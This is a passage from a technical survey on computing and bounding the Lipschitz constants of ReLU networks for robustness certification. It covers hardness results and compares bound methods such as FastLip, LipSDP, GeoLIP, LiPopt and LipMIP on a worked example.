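3. Let z be a vector in Z of length R, and choose v with ‖v‖p = 1 and z · v = R. Then f(v) is at least R and f(0) is 0, so the constant is no smaller than R.

The vector (2, 0) in the square above has length 2 in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and no other vector in the square is longer, so F1 + F2 has Lipschitz constant 2 under perturbations measured in any of these norms.

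Z always has a longest vector at a corner, where each segment contributes either nothing or all of wi. So for these networks the true constant equals the formal one, and the approximation factors in the table apply to both. With negative output weights, f is the difference between two functions of this kind, each with its own zonotope. Their gradients can then cancel at every input where they would have to add up to reach the formal constant, so the true constant can be smaller.

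The maximum cut problem also shows how the difficulty depends on the norm. Consider a network with one input per edge of a graph, one hidden unit per vertex, and the columns of C as weight vectors. Its Lipschitz constant is the maximum cut for ℓ∞ perturbations, the square root of the maximum cut for ℓ2 perturbations, and 1 for ℓ1 perturbations. Computing the constant for such networks is therefore NP-hard in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 cases and trivial in the ℓ1 case.

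### True constants and the independent set problem

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to every ℓp norm, including ℓ1, for which the formal constant can be computed in one pass over the weights. The true ℓ1 constant is hard to compute because it also requires determining which activation patterns actually occur.

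With one more hidden layer, even rough approximation becomes hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed this by encoding the independent set problem in a network. An independent set is a group of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them, and the problem asks for the largest such group. The construction has five steps:

1. The network has one input per vertex. The first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1, using ψ(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) − 1. An input near 1 means that the vertex is in the group, and an input near −1 means that it is not.
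2. The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex. If vertex i has k neighbours, its unit receives ψ(xi) minus the sum of ψ(xj) over the neighbours, minus a threshold of k + 1 − ε, for a small ε. The part before the threshold is at most k + 1. The unit is therefore on only if xi is above 1 − ε and the inputs of all its neighbours are below −1 + ε.
3. Two adjacent vertices can never have active units at the same time, since each would need the other's input to be near −1. The active units always form an independent set. Conversely, every independent set occurs, if one places the inputs just inside 1 and −1.
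4. The output adds up the second-layer units, each divided by its k + 1. At the inputs from step 3, the gradient of an active unit then has k + 1 non-zero entries of size 1/(k + 1), so its ℓ1 norm is 1.
5. The gradients of different active units never cancel. Where xi is near 1, only unit i contributes to entry i, and the contribution is positive. Where xi is near −1, only neighbours of i contribute, and all the contributions are negative. The ℓ1 norm of the whole gradient is therefore the number of active units.

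The Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ perturbations is thus the size of the largest independent set. For a path of three vertices, this set consists of the two ends. Near the input (1, −1, 1), the units for both ends are on, and their gradients, (½, −½, 0) and (0, −½, ½), sum to (½, −1, ½), which has ℓ1 norm 2.

For ℓ1 perturbations, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input, which must be near 1 for any second-layer unit to be active. The slope along this input is half the number of active units and is the largest entry of the gradient.

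The largest independent set is among the hardest quantities to approximate. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant of every ReLU network with d inputs within a factor of d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. This hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The constant in this construction always lies between 1 and d, so an approximation within a factor of d would be nearly useless.

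### No factor at all for three layers

In 2025, Froese and others strengthened this result by showing that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers. Any such approximation must return 0 when the constant is 0 and a positive number otherwise, so it is enough to build networks for which telling these two cases apart is hard.

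A construction by Froese and colleagues starts with a graph whose vertices each have one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains a k-coloured clique, which is a group of k vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex of that colour corresponds to a particular value of the input. For every colour, hidden units produce a narrow spike of height 1 at each of these values. For every pair of colours, further units produce a ridge of height 1 wherever the two inputs add up to the same total as the values of two vertices joined by an edge. No two pairs of vertices have the same total, so each ridge identifies one edge.

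All spikes and ridges reach height 1 together only at a k-coloured clique, where their sum is k + k(k − 1)/2. Without such a clique, the sum is at most k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 everywhere. Subtracting this bound gives a function that is positive somewhere if and only if such a clique exists. Applying one more ReLU then gives a three-layer network that is 0 everywhere if there is no such clique and has a positive Lipschitz constant otherwise.

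The hardness results for three layers are consistent with the factors of 1.783 and 1.253, which hold for two-layer networks and compare the computed bound with the formal constant. The hardness results concern the true constant, which can be far smaller than the formal one. For example, take the independent set network for a graph in which all 100 vertices are connected to each other. No two of its second-layer units can be on together, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant also covers the case where all 100 are on. Each input then has slope 1/100 through its own unit and a total of −99/100 through the others, so each entry of the gradient is −0.98 and the ℓ1 norm is 98.

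Even with two layers, the constant factors give little information about the true constant if some output weights are negative. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) − … alternates between slopes of 1 and −1, so its true constant is 1 however many terms it has. Its formal constant grows with every second term, because the definition allows a pattern in which only the units with positive weights are active.

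### Networks with few inputs

A zonotope built from m segments in d dimensions has at most about m^(d−1) corners, so when the number of inputs d is small, one can list them all and take the one with the largest norm. Froese and colleagues show that this works for every ℓp norm. The running time is polynomial for each fixed d, but d appears in the exponent. With 1,000 hidden units and 10 inputs, the estimate is 10^27 corners.

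A better algorithm would confine the effect of d to a separate factor of the running time. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) times a polynomial in the size of the network, where g may grow arbitrarily fast but the degree of the polynomial does not depend on d. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if such an algorithm for it would yield one for a whole class of problems that researchers presume have none, such as finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph, with k as the parameter.

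For convex networks, Froese and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 constant takes only polynomial time and that the ℓ∞ constant is fixed-parameter tractable. The zonotope shows why. The ℓq length of z is the maximum of z · v over all v with ‖v‖p ≤ 1, and the maximum of z · v over the zonotope is f(v). So once the biases are zero,

L = the maximum of f(v) over all v with ‖v‖p ≤ 1.

A convex function on a ball with flat sides is largest at a corner. For d inputs, the ℓ1 ball has 2d corners, so 2d evaluations of the network give the ℓ1 constant. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners, which means 1,024 evaluations for 10 inputs, however many hidden units the network has. For the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, the 2^784 evaluations are infeasible. For F1 + F2 in the worked network, the four corners of the ℓ∞ ball give the values 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the constant is 2.

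For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the ball is round and has no finite list of corners. Whether some other method could make these cases fixed-parameter tractable was an open problem posed at COLT 2025, a learning theory conference. Under the usual assumptions, no method can, because Das and colleagues prove that for every fixed rational p in this range, computing the constant of a convex two-layer network is W[1]-hard in d. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, listing all the corners is essentially the best possible method.

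The proofs use the same roundness. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, who independently proved the ℓ2 case, encode a choice among m candidates by placing m points on a half circle and adding their mirror images through the centre. The resulting polygon is a shifted zonotope with only m segments. Its corners lie on the circle and all its other points lie inside, so a longest vector must be a corner, which corresponds to a candidate. Each corner also carries a label in further coordinates. When two choices must agree, their labels are added in shared coordinates, and two unit vectors add up to length 2 only if they are equal. The longest vector then reaches a certain length only if all choices are consistent, which happens only if the original graph problem has a solution. In ℓ1 or ℓ∞ the "circle" is a square, and a point between two corners of the polygon can be as long as the corners, so this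 construction no longer forces a choice.

An AI pipeline independently proved the ℓ2 case. According to Das and colleagues, its proof encodes the search for a k-coloured clique in 2k + 1 dimensions, while theirs uses 2k. All the proofs they compare, including one by Cao and others for every rational p between 1 and ∞, place points on or near a two-dimensional circle.

Approximate answers are easier to compute. Fixed-parameter algorithms exist for any fixed relative error ε, such as 1%. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that higher accuracy takes a lot of computation: unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic algorithm approximates the ℓ2 constant in time g(d) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε.

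Without convexity, having few inputs helps even less. Froese and colleagues show that computing the Lipschitz constant of a general two-layer network is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d for every ℓp norm, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In deeper networks, the problem can be hard even with a single input. Li and colleagues start from the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying it n times in a row produces 2^n linear pieces, one for each way of setting n yes/no variables. Further layers turn a problem about logical formulas into one about slopes, so approximating the Lipschitz constant of such a network within any factor below 22/21 is NP-hard.

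### The cost of converting between norms

An analyst who needs an ℓ∞ certificate but has a method for ℓ2 can convert the result. If no entry of a perturbation exceeds ε, its ℓ2 length is at most √d · ε, where d is again the number of inputs. Therefore

L(∞→β) ≤ √d · L(2→β).

The factor √d is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 55 for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. How much the conversion overestimates depends on the gradient. If all d entries of the gradient have the same absolute value, its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm, and the conversion is exact. If the gradient has a single non-zero entry, the two norms are equal, and the converted bound is too large by a factor of √d.

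In the other direction, an ℓ∞ constant is a valid ℓ2 bound with no conversion factor, but it can be up to √d times too large when the gradient is spread evenly across the d input coordinates.

Wang and colleagues consider such converted bounds too loose for practical use and recommend adapting the method to the attacker's norm instead. For convex two-layer networks, computing the ℓ∞ constant exactly is NP-hard, but it can be approximated directly to within a factor of 1.783. Converting from the ℓ2 constant can loosen the bound by a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10, even if the ℓ2 constant is exact. A certificate that should cover changes of 8 brightness levels per value would then cover only 0.14 of a level, which is less than the smallest change an image file can store.

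## Methods that compute upper bounds

Exact Lipschitz constants take too long to compute for most networks, but a certificate needs only an upper bound. The methods that require the least computation bound each layer separately, while others use more computation to account for how units and layers interact. We compare the methods below on the margin F1 − F2 of the worked network under ℓ∞ perturbations. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, and the methods return values between 2 and 4.

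### Products of layer norms

The product of the layers' operator norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the ReLUs between the layers are 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm. The early bound for AlexNet is such a product.

The attacker's norm fixes α, but we can choose the norms between the layers freely, provided they chain: the norm on the output side of one layer must be the norm on the input side of the next. For the margin of the worked network, the second layer is the single row (1, −1), whose operator norm is a dual norm:

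| Norm between the layers | Norm of W from ℓ∞ | Norm of the row (1, −1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | √2 | 2.83 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Using ℓ∞ throughout, the usual choice, gives an upper bound twice the true constant, while using ℓ1 between the layers gives the exact value. But the operator norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is NP-hard to compute for large matrices, so in practice people mostly choose among norms with simple formulas.

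Converting an ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ also produces a chain, with an extra identity layer at the start whose norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is √d, where d is the number of inputs. For one hidden layer, *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives this bound as √d times the largest singular value of W times the ℓ2 norm of the output weights. In the worked network all three factors are √2, so the bound is 2.83, the same as multiplying the exact ℓ2 constant, 2, by √2.

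The product of the layer norms can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant if one layer's output is measured in a different norm from the next layer's input. Under ℓ1 perturbations, W has norm 1 from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, and the row (1, −1) has norm 1 if its input is measured in ℓ1. The product is 1, but the true constant is 2. The first norm bounds only the largest change in any hidden unit, while applying the second requires a bound on the sum of the absolute changes.

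Layer products are global bounds and do not depend on the biases or the input region. They also do not account for whether one layer can produce the change that the next layer magnifies most. To reach the value 4 in the worked network, an input change of size 1 would have to raise one hidden unit by 2 and lower the other by 2. But W maps (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2), so only one unit can change by 2 at a time.

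This loss compounds with depth. Wang and colleagues computed layer products for networks trained on MNIST, using ℓ∞ throughout. The product was about 9,000 for a three-layer network and 82 million for an eight-layer one. The largest gradient norms at 200,000 random inputs were 312 and 1,131, respectively. These are lower bounds, so the true constants lie between them and the products. Products tend to be tighter in ℓ2. For a two-layer network with 256 hidden units, the product was 2.4 times the largest sampled gradient norm in ℓ2 and 8.8 times in ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why training with layer products has worked for ℓ2 perturbations but not for ℓ∞.

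### Intervals for the entries of the Jacobian

Within a small ball around an input, many ReLU units cannot switch between on and off. *FastLip*, introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses this to compute local upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. It sorts the units into those that stay on throughout the ball, those that stay off, and those that may switch.

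For the first layer this is easy. Over a ball of radius R around x0, a unit with weights w and bias b receives values between w · x0 + b − R‖w‖α\* and w · x0 + b + R‖w‖α\*. For deeper layers, Weng and colleagues enclose each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If its input y ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

Replacing the ReLUs with these lines bounds the input of every deeper unit above and below by linear functions of x. The dual norm gives the extreme values of these functions over the ball, so the procedure works for any ℓp norm.

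The next step bounds the entries of the Jacobian. Units that are always on have slope 1, units that are always off have slope 0, and undecided units may have any slope from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic turns these ranges into lower and upper bounds on each entry.

On the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the input (2, 1) of the worked network, the input to the first unit ranges from 1 to 5, so that unit is always on. The input to the second ranges from −1 to 3, so that unit can be on or off, and we write b for its slope. The gradient of the margin is (1 − b, 1 + b), so its first entry lies between 0 and 1 and its second between 1 and 2. Interval methods bound each entry separately, and adding the largest values gives a bound of 3 on the ℓ1 norm. This is better than the layer product of 4, but it is still loose because both entries depend on the same b and cannot reach their largest values together.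 Their sum is 2 for every b.

FastLip and its companion *Fast-Lin*, which bounds the scores directly instead of their slopes, could handle networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core. That was a large advance in 2018, when exact verifiers could take hours on networks with a few hundred units.

### Linear bounds and branching

*RecurJac*, published in 2019, is a tighter version of FastLip. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that RecurJac is a special case of a more general scheme, which follows the chain rule backwards from the output.

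The scheme starts with the weights of the last layer. At each hidden layer it multiplies the derivatives accumulated so far by the slopes of the units, then by the layer's weight matrix. The difficult case is an accumulated derivative J that can have either sign, with L < 0 < U as its limits, at a unit whose slope s is also undecided. For a known J, the product J·s lies between 0 and J. RecurJac replaces this range by the whole interval from L to U, regardless of J. Shi and colleagues use two sloping lines instead:

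−L(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ J·s ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For L = −1.5 and U = 1.5, the interval is 3 wide, while the lines are 1.5 apart. Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid line is tighter at any point between L and U.

The larger benefit is that terms in the linear expressions can cancel as they propagate backward through the network. In the example above, both gradient entries are non-negative, so their ℓ1 norm is their sum, (1 − b) + (1 + b). The slope b cancels, and the bound is exactly 2. The margin at (2, 1) is 2, so the layer product certifies a radius of 0.5, intervals certify 0.67, and linear bounds certify 1, which is the true distance to a tie.

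When linear bounds are still too loose, Shi and colleagues pick an undecided unit and bound the gradient norm twice, once with the unit on and once with it off. The larger of the two results is valid for the whole ball. Repeating this gives a branch-and-bound search, which can stop at any time and return the largest bound among the remaining cases. Because each split can double the number of cases, the search starts with the units that have the largest gap between their two linear bounds, weighted by the gap's effect on the final norm.

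The following averages are for ℓ∞ balls around the first 100 test images, computed without branching. TinyImageNet contains photographs somewhat larger than those in CIFAR-10.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
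| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

RecurJac's original program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues implemented its intervals in their own program. Their gain over RecurJac grows from a factor of 1.6 on the smallest network to 28 on the largest. Branching for about a minute lowered the bound from 688 to 397 on a smaller network but only from 5,473 to 5,459 on a larger one, because only a small share of the larger network's units can be split in that time.

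A tighter bound may still be too loose to be useful. These constants are computed with the ℓ∞ norm on the scores, so certifying a radius of one brightness level, 1/255, requires a margin of more than 2L/255. That is about 3 for L = 397 and more than 8,000 for L = 1.05 million.

Beyond robustness, the intervals for Jacobian entries can prove that an output rises with an input, which must be true if the entry's lower limit is positive. Shi and colleagues used this to check a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. They proved that the predicted score rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people in the test set, compared with 95 using RecurJac.

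Like the formal constant, even the linear bounds may include activation patterns that no input in the ball produces.

### A semidefinite bound on the gradient's ℓ1 norm

Interval and linear methods treat the activation slopes one unit at a time, whereas a semidefinite program can handle them all together. Raghunathan and colleagues developed a semidefinite bound for networks with one hidden layer under ℓ∞ perturbations.

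For such a network, the formal Lipschitz constant is half the ℓ∞-to-ℓ1 norm of a matrix. Raghunathan and colleagues bound it with the relaxation from the previous section, which replaces signs with unit vectors.

For the margin of the worked network, the relaxed problem is to maximize

½ · (‖s1 − s2‖2 + ‖s1 + s2 + 2·s0‖2)

over unit vectors s0, s1 and s2, where s1 and s2 belong to the two hidden units and s0 to the extra column of the matrix. The maximum occurs when s1 and s2 are perpendicular and s0 points halfway between them. Its value is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which is above the true constant of 2 but below the layer products of 4 and 2.83.

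Like the formal constant, the bound is global and depends only on the weights, so solving one semidefinite program per pair of classes is enough for all images. Certifying a new image then requires only its margins.

Raghunathan and colleagues also used the bound in training. Solving a semidefinite program after every weight update would be too slow, so they worked with its dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Any choice of the dual variables gives a valid upper bound, and minimizing over them tightens it. They could therefore adjust the dual variables and the weights together and have a valid certificate at every step.

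The resulting MNIST network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images. The certificate guaranteed that no perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel, about 25 brightness levels, could raise the error above 35%. This 2018 certificate was one of the first two of its kind that could also be optimized during training. Because the network was trained to make the bound small, the result does not show how well the bound works on ordinary networks.

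### LipSDP: from slope limits to a matrix inequality

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) derive a semidefinite program in a different way, which extends to any number of layers. Their method, *LipSDP*, bounds the global Lipschitz constant with the ℓ2 norm on both inputs and outputs.

Take two inputs that differ by Δ. Let pi = wi · Δ be the resulting change in the input of hidden unit i, and let qi be the change in its output. Because the slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, qi lies between 0 and pi. We can write this as a single inequality:

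qi · (pi − qi) ≥ 0.

For an activation with slopes between a and b, the inequality becomes (qi − a·pi)(b·pi − qi) ≥ 0.

Suppose the network has one output with weights u. We want to prove that (u · q)² ≤ ρ‖Δ‖2², since √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Multiply the inequality of each unit by a number 2λi ≥ 0 and add up the results. The sum is never negative, so it is enough to find ρ and λ for which

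(u · q)² − ρ‖Δ‖2² + 2 · Σ λi·qi·(pi − qi) ≤ 0

holds for all lists Δ and q, including those that the network cannot produce. The left-hand side contains only squares and products of the entries of Δ and q. With T as the diagonal matrix of the λi and I as the identity matrix, it is the quadratic form of the block matrix

| | Δ | q |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | −ρI | WᵀT |
| q | TW | −2T + uᵀu |

The inequality holds for all Δ and q exactly when this matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Since its entries are linear in ρ and the λi, a semidefinite program can find the smallest ρ.

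For the margin of the worked network, we can check the solution by hand. Choose λ1 = λ2 = 2 and ρ = 4. Because p1 = Δ1 + Δ2 and p2 = Δ1 − Δ2, we have ‖Δ‖2² = (p1² + p2²)/2. The left-hand side then simplifies to

−(q1 + q2)² − 2(p1 − q1)² − 2(p2 − q2)²,

which is never positive. This proves that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at most √4 = 2, its true value.

In deeper networks, the change in a later unit's input is a weighted sum of the output changes in the previous layer, so the same argument applies with one inequality per hidden unit in the whole network. For networks with several outputs, the squared length of the change in the output vector replaces (u · q)². The biases cancel at the start, and the argument is not restricted to a particular region of the input space.

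Fazlyab and colleagues offer a version with one multiplier λi per unit and a faster, looser version with one per layer. A third version, which couples different units, does not always give an upper bound. With 3,000 units in a single hidden layer, the per-unit version took 12 minutes and the per-layer version 8. For very deep networks, they cut the network into short pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which let the per-unit version handle 500 hidden layers of 100 units each in 12 minutes. Each cut can loosen the bound, as layer products do, because multiplying ignores whether the worst cases of neighbouring pieces can occur together.

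For other norms, Fazlyab and colleagues give a general formula that multiplies the ℓ2 bound by n^(1/p − 1/q), with perturbations measured in ℓq and outputs in ℓp. The derivation works only if p is at most 2 and q is at least 2, a restriction they do not state. The formula fails, for example, with ℓ∞ on both sides, where it gives a factor of 1. The map that sends (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, 0) has constant √2 from ℓ2 to ℓ2 and 2 from ℓ∞ to ℓ∞, so the factor must be at least √2.

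### GeoLIP: the same argument for ℓ∞

Wang and colleagues avoid the conversion by building the ℓ∞ norm into the semidefinite program. They call the resulting tool *GeoLIP*. If the ℓ∞ size of Δ is at most 1, then 1 − Δj² ≥ 0 for every input coordinate j. Each of these inequalities gets its own multiplier τj ≥ 0. It is then enough to find a number ζ and multipliers for which

2(u · q) − ζ + Σ τj·(1 − Δj²) + 2 · Σ λi·qi·(pi − qi) ≤ 0

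holds for all Δ and q. Both sums are non-negative for changes that the network can produce, so u · q is at most ζ/2, which is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The inequalities for the hidden units are the same as in LipSDP, and only the description of the perturbation has changed.

On the worked network, the best multipliers give ζ/2 = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, the same value as the bound of Raghunathan and colleagues. This agreement follows from a result of Wang and colleagues. They show that for two-layer networks, their ℓ∞ bound and that of Raghunathan and colleagues are the same semidefinite program up to notation, and that the version with multipliers is its dual. Similarly, LipSDP is the dual of the program for the ℓ2 problem that replaces the units' on/off choices with unit vectors. In tests on five MNIST networks with 8 to 256 hidden units, LipSDP and this program returned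 identical values.

Because of the duality, the approximation factors for two-layer networks, 1.783 for ℓ∞ and 1.253 for ℓ2, also apply to GeoLIP and LipSDP. Either the version with unit vectors or the version with multipliers can be used to compute the bound. With 256 hidden units, the ℓ∞ bound took 71 seconds per class with unit vectors and 976 with multipliers, but only the version with multipliers extends directly to deeper networks.

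For the eight-layer network whose layer product was 82 million, GeoLIP computed a bound of 8,327 in about five and a half minutes per class. The bound is still more than seven times the largest sampled gradient norm. No approximation factor is known for more than two layers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the relaxation, from activation patterns that never occur, or from sampling that missed the steepest region. Like LipSDP, GeoLIP bounds the formal constant over the whole input space.

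### Polynomial optimization

Latorre and colleagues treat the formal constant as the maximum of a polynomial. For a network with weight matrices W1, …, Wd and a single output, the *norm-gradient polynomial* is

p(t, s1, …, s(d−1)) = tᵀ · W1ᵀ · Diag(s1) · W2ᵀ · … · Diag(s(d−1)) · Wdᵀ,

where si lists the slopes in hidden layer i and Diag(si) is the diagonal matrix with these slopes. The product after tᵀ is the gradient, and maximizing over all t of α-length at most 1 gives its dual norm. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the entries of t lie between −1 and 1 and the slopes between 0 and 1. For the margin of the worked network, with slopes s1 and s2 for the two units,

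p = t1·(s1 − s2) + t2·(s1 + s2).

A number λ is an upper bound on p if λ − p is never negative on the permitted range. The method, *LiPopt*, proves this by writing λ − p as a sum of products whose factors are all non-negative. For the worked network it succeeds with λ = 2:

2 − p = (1 + t1)(1 − s1) + (1 − t1)(1 − s2) + (1 − t2)(s1 + s2).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the identity. Every factor there is non-negative, so p never exceeds 2. This bound is exact, whereas GeoLIP gave 2.41.

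To find such an identity, LiPopt lists all products up to a chosen degree k and gives each an unknown weight of at least 0. Comparing the coefficients on both sides yields linear equations for the weights, so a linear program can find the smallest λ. The degree k must be at least d, the number of weight matrices, because p has degree d. Higher degrees allow more products and never give a worse bound. The bounds converge to the maximum of p as k grows, by a theorem Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1964.

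The drawback is that the number of products grows quickly with the degree. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 1.5 million at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. Latorre and colleagues leave out products of units that no path through the network connects, which helps most when many weights are zero. They trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. For the score of the digit 8 under ℓ∞ perturbations, the layer product was 691.5 and a semidefinite relaxation gave 98.8. LiPopt gave 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4. The largest sampled gradient norm was 84.2, so the degree 4 bound is at most 5% too high.

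Without this sparsity, the method soon becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues estimated that degree 3 would take at least 200 hours for a fully connected MNIST network with only 8 hidden units. They therefore compared GeoLIP with LiPopt at degree 2, which limits the comparison to two-layer networks. GeoLIP's bound was 21% lower with 8 hidden units and 58% lower with 256, hence the 20–60% improvement they report. LiPopt gives the lower bound on the worked network, so neither method is always tighter.

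LiPopt can use any norm whose unit ball can be described by polynomial inequalities, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2. It can also compute local bounds for inputs from a small ball, where the slopes of many units have a narrower range than 0 to 1. In experiments on random networks, these local bounds were clearly below the global ones. Latorre and colleagues prove their theorem only for smooth activations, but the bound is also valid for ReLU networks, because the maximum of p is the formal constant of the ReLU network.

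### Deep networks, one layer at a time

LipSDP becomes slow for deep networks because it handles all layers in one large matrix. Most of the matrix entries are zero, since changes in one layer interact only with those in adjacent layers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses this structure to replace the large problem with a sequence of small ones, and computes local bounds from ℓ2 to ℓ2.

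The algorithm resembles solving a system of equations by eliminating one variable at a time. Once the multipliers of the first layer are fixed, a single matrix no larger than that layer captures its effect on all later layers. The algorithm passes this matrix to the second layer, chooses that layer's multipliers, computes the next matrix, and continues to the output. Each step uses the weights of only two consecutive layers, so the total time grows linearly with depth.

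For given multipliers, the small conditions hold if and only if the large matrix inequality does, so the elimination is exact. The algorithm loses tightness by choosing the multipliers in sequence. At each layer, it picks those that give the smallest bound for the part of the network up to the next layer, and these may not be the best ones for the whole network.

The same matrices provide the local information, since they give a Lipschitz bound for the input of each unit at each layer. Multiplying this bound by the radius of the ball gives the range of values the unit can receive. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. The algorithm uses these ranges to narrow the slope limits before it chooses the multipliers, and Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower limits never worsen the bound from the full matrix inequality.

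In the worked network, consider the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around (−1, 3). The two hidden units have inputs 2 and −4 at the centre, and each input can change by at most √2 within the ball, so the first unit stays on and the second stays off. The network is therefore linear in the ball, and the margin has gradient (1, 1). The local constant is √2, compared with a global constant of 2.

Three versions trade precision for speed:

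- **Acc** chooses a separate multiplier for every unit by solving a small semidefinite program at each layer.
- **Fast** uses a single multiplier per layer, which also takes a small semidefinite program.
- **CF** computes the multiplier of each layer from a closed formula, without any semidefinite program.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested these versions on networks with random weights, five inputs and two outputs. On networks of up to 25 layers, Acc was about as tight as LipSDP, and its running time grew only linearly with depth. They then tested networks with up to 70 layers and 120 units per layer, with a 60-minute time limit. LipSDP exceeded the limit unless they split the networks into pieces of 10 layers and ran three pieces in parallel. Acc took roughly as long as this version of LipSDP but needed only one processor core, while CF finished almost instantly.

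For one network with 60 layers, the local bound from Acc on a ball of radius 1 was more than a billion times smaller than the global bound from LipSDP. The network was nearly flat in that ball, so this factor does not measure the quality of the decomposition. Results on smaller balls are more informative. For a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the layer product was 31 billion, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. The bounds from Acc dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and those from Fast at 1/125, and at smaller radii both came close to the gradient norm. The gradient norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so neither method's bounds can be improved much at those radii.

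Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certificates for an MNIST classifier trained with a penalty on large derivatives. It had three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% accuracy. For 20 test images, they used the Fast version to compute local bounds on balls with radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The average certified ℓ2 radius was 6.14 times the radius obtained from the layer product bound of 236. This gain is much smaller than on the random networks, partly because the layer product accumulates less error over only four weight matrices.

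Using the method against ℓ∞ perturbations would lose part of the gain. The smallest ℓ2 ball containing an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an MNIST image has radius 28ε. More units are undecided in this larger ball, so the local bound rises, and converting the bound to ℓ∞ can then multiply it by up to 28.

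## Exact computation and the measured error of the bounds

Measuring how far an upper bound lies above the true Lipschitz constant requires knowing the true constant. Algorithms can compute it for small ReLU networks, although the hardness results imply that the running time can grow exponentially. One approach translates the problem into a form that general-purpose solvers accept, and another searches the activation regions directly.

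### LipMIP: both passes as linear inequalities

A mixed-integer program maximizes a linear function of variables that satisfy linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be 0 or 1. *LipMIP*, the exact algorithm of Jordan and Dimakis, introduces a variable for every quantity computed in evaluating a gradient. The forward pass computes the input of each unit, layer by layer, and so determines which units are on. The backward pass starts from the output weights and multiplies by the weight matrices back to the input, setting the derivative to zero at every unit that is off. The network's input x is also a variable, so the solver searches for the x with the largest gradient norm.

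Both passes consist of three operations. The affine operation y = Wx + b is already a linear equation. The on/off operation sets a variable a to 1 if a unit's input z is positive and to 0 if it is negative. If z is certain to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, two inequalities achieve this:

l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

They confine z to the range from 0 to u when a = 1, and to the range from l to 0 when a = 0.

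The switch operation multiplies a number v by a. The forward pass needs it because ReLU(z) = a·z, and the backward pass needs it to pass on or block a derivative. A product of two variables is not linear, but if a is 0 or 1 and v lies between l and u, four linear inequalities define y = a·v exactly:

y ≥ v − u·(1 − a), y ≤ v − l·(1 − a), y ≥ l·a, y ≤ u·a.

When a = 1, the first two force y = v, and when a = 0, the last two force y = 0.

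The on/off inequalities in Jordan and Dimakis's appendix differ from the ones above and would exclude valid inputs. For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, neither value of a allows z = 2. This is probably only a misprint, since LipMIP and an independent exact algorithm returned the same constant in a later test.

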